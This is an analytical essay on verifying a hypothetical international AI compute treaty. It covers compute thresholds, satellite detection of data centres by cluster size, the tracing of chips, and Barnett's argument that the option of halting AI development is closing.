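These proposals appeared after DeepSeek and o1, when the weaknesses of compute thresholds were well known. Their advocates still relied on compute because they think the alternatives are worse. Barnett bases his plan on the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. His central reason for relying on compute is that inspectors have some chance of finding a training run but very little chance of finding a model in use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it.

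A state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove this to a rival. Training produces many copies on many machines, and the parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Barnett therefore sees the training run as the last point at which states can check one another, and thinks capability tests come too late.

The choice also means that states would give up less under an agreement. Under Barnett's plan, people could keep using existing AI systems, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. If monitors could not tell permitted work from forbidden training, states could switch their chips off instead and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but they would lose everything useful those chips were doing.

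The plan needs a much higher standard of proof than a reporting law does. Barnett says comprehensive monitoring matters less for governments that accept lower assurance, such as those that rely on liability or on companies' safety reports. So a failure of treaty verification would not by itself discredit the European or Californian thresholds, because those laws, unlike an agreement to prevent any catastrophically dangerous model, can tolerate some missed models.

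### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors must keep monitored chips from being used for forbidden training, ensure that every new chip goes into a monitored site, and find hidden chips. They ask how each task changes as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

The first two tasks hold up fairly well, on their account. Inspectors at a site can cut its power if nothing else works. New chips come from a few factories, where states could halt production. Hidden chips are harder to deal with, because smaller data centres look more like other buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000, its cooling resembles that of a hospital or a hotel. With 100, it fits into a 12-metre container.

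Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one analysis, in which a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. They put the limit of reliable detection at roughly 10,000 chips, if nobody is trying to hide them.

What that limit means for a treaty depends on its ceiling. The times below assume H100s at 40% utilisation:

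| Chips in the cluster | Detection by satellite | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Reliable unless hidden | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly reliable unless hidden | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Hard | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | No visible sign | 10 months | 8 years | Centuries |

States could enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ largely by satellite, since any cluster able to exceed it within a year or two would be enormous. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would give more protection against better algorithms, but a site that looks like a hotel could exceed it in a month. Satellites would therefore be much less useful for enforcing the lower ceiling, and an agreement at that level would have to rely on accounting for the chips themselves.

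Nobody can yet locate all the world's advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could leave only about a million without a known owner. Epoch AI had located data centres holding only 15% of the total, but its researchers were looking for the largest sites and had no inspection powers, so a treaty organisation should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

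They found that the eight proposals focus mostly on supervising known chips and less on finding hidden ones. If finding hidden chips fails, they write, the regime monitors "only the compute that actors choose to show."

### The argument that the option is closing

Barnett's paper of August 2026 asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He lists 15 developments that would make a halt harder and rates how easily anyone could reverse each. The ratings are his own judgement:

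| Reversal | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; greater gains from inference; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | Chips that nobody can trace; chip factories in more countries; an economy that depends on AI |
| Possible | Political influence of AI companies; states that refuse inspections; weak enforcement |

The political obstacles are mostly in the last group. Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He expects leaders to refuse such inspections of data centres today but to reconsider if they come to fear a catastrophe. By then the technical developments in the first group may have gone too far, so he wants governments to act before they are convinced.

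He gives several signs that this is happening. Chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales. Most remain in large American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. This matters for a treaty because a hidden training run needs a certain number of chips, not a large share of the world's supply. AI companies are also trying to automate AI research. A model that could do this would be dangerous by his definition even if it could not harm anyone directly, and it would make rules aimed at human researchers much less useful.

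Barnett's argument is weakest on timing. He admits that nobody knows how many untraced chips would be too many, or how to recognise in advance a model that could set off dangerous development, and concludes that governments should be cautious. The same reasoning would have supported action in 2020 and will support it in 2030, so governments cannot use it to judge how much time they have. Koopmanschap and Barten are also less worried than he is about part of the list, since they expect chip production to stay concentrated in the coming years.

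His recommendations are less demanding than a halt. He would have governments locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and steer small buyers towards renting from large data centres. American policy in 2026 served some of these aims and worked against others. The licences for H200s created a record of the buyers, which smuggling does not, and the November rule required foreign data centres to answer questions about their customers. But the Bureau had also approved the transfer of hundreds of thousands of chips to companies in China, the country whose compliance an agreement would most need to verify, and a licence does not give American inspectors the right to enter Chinese data centres.
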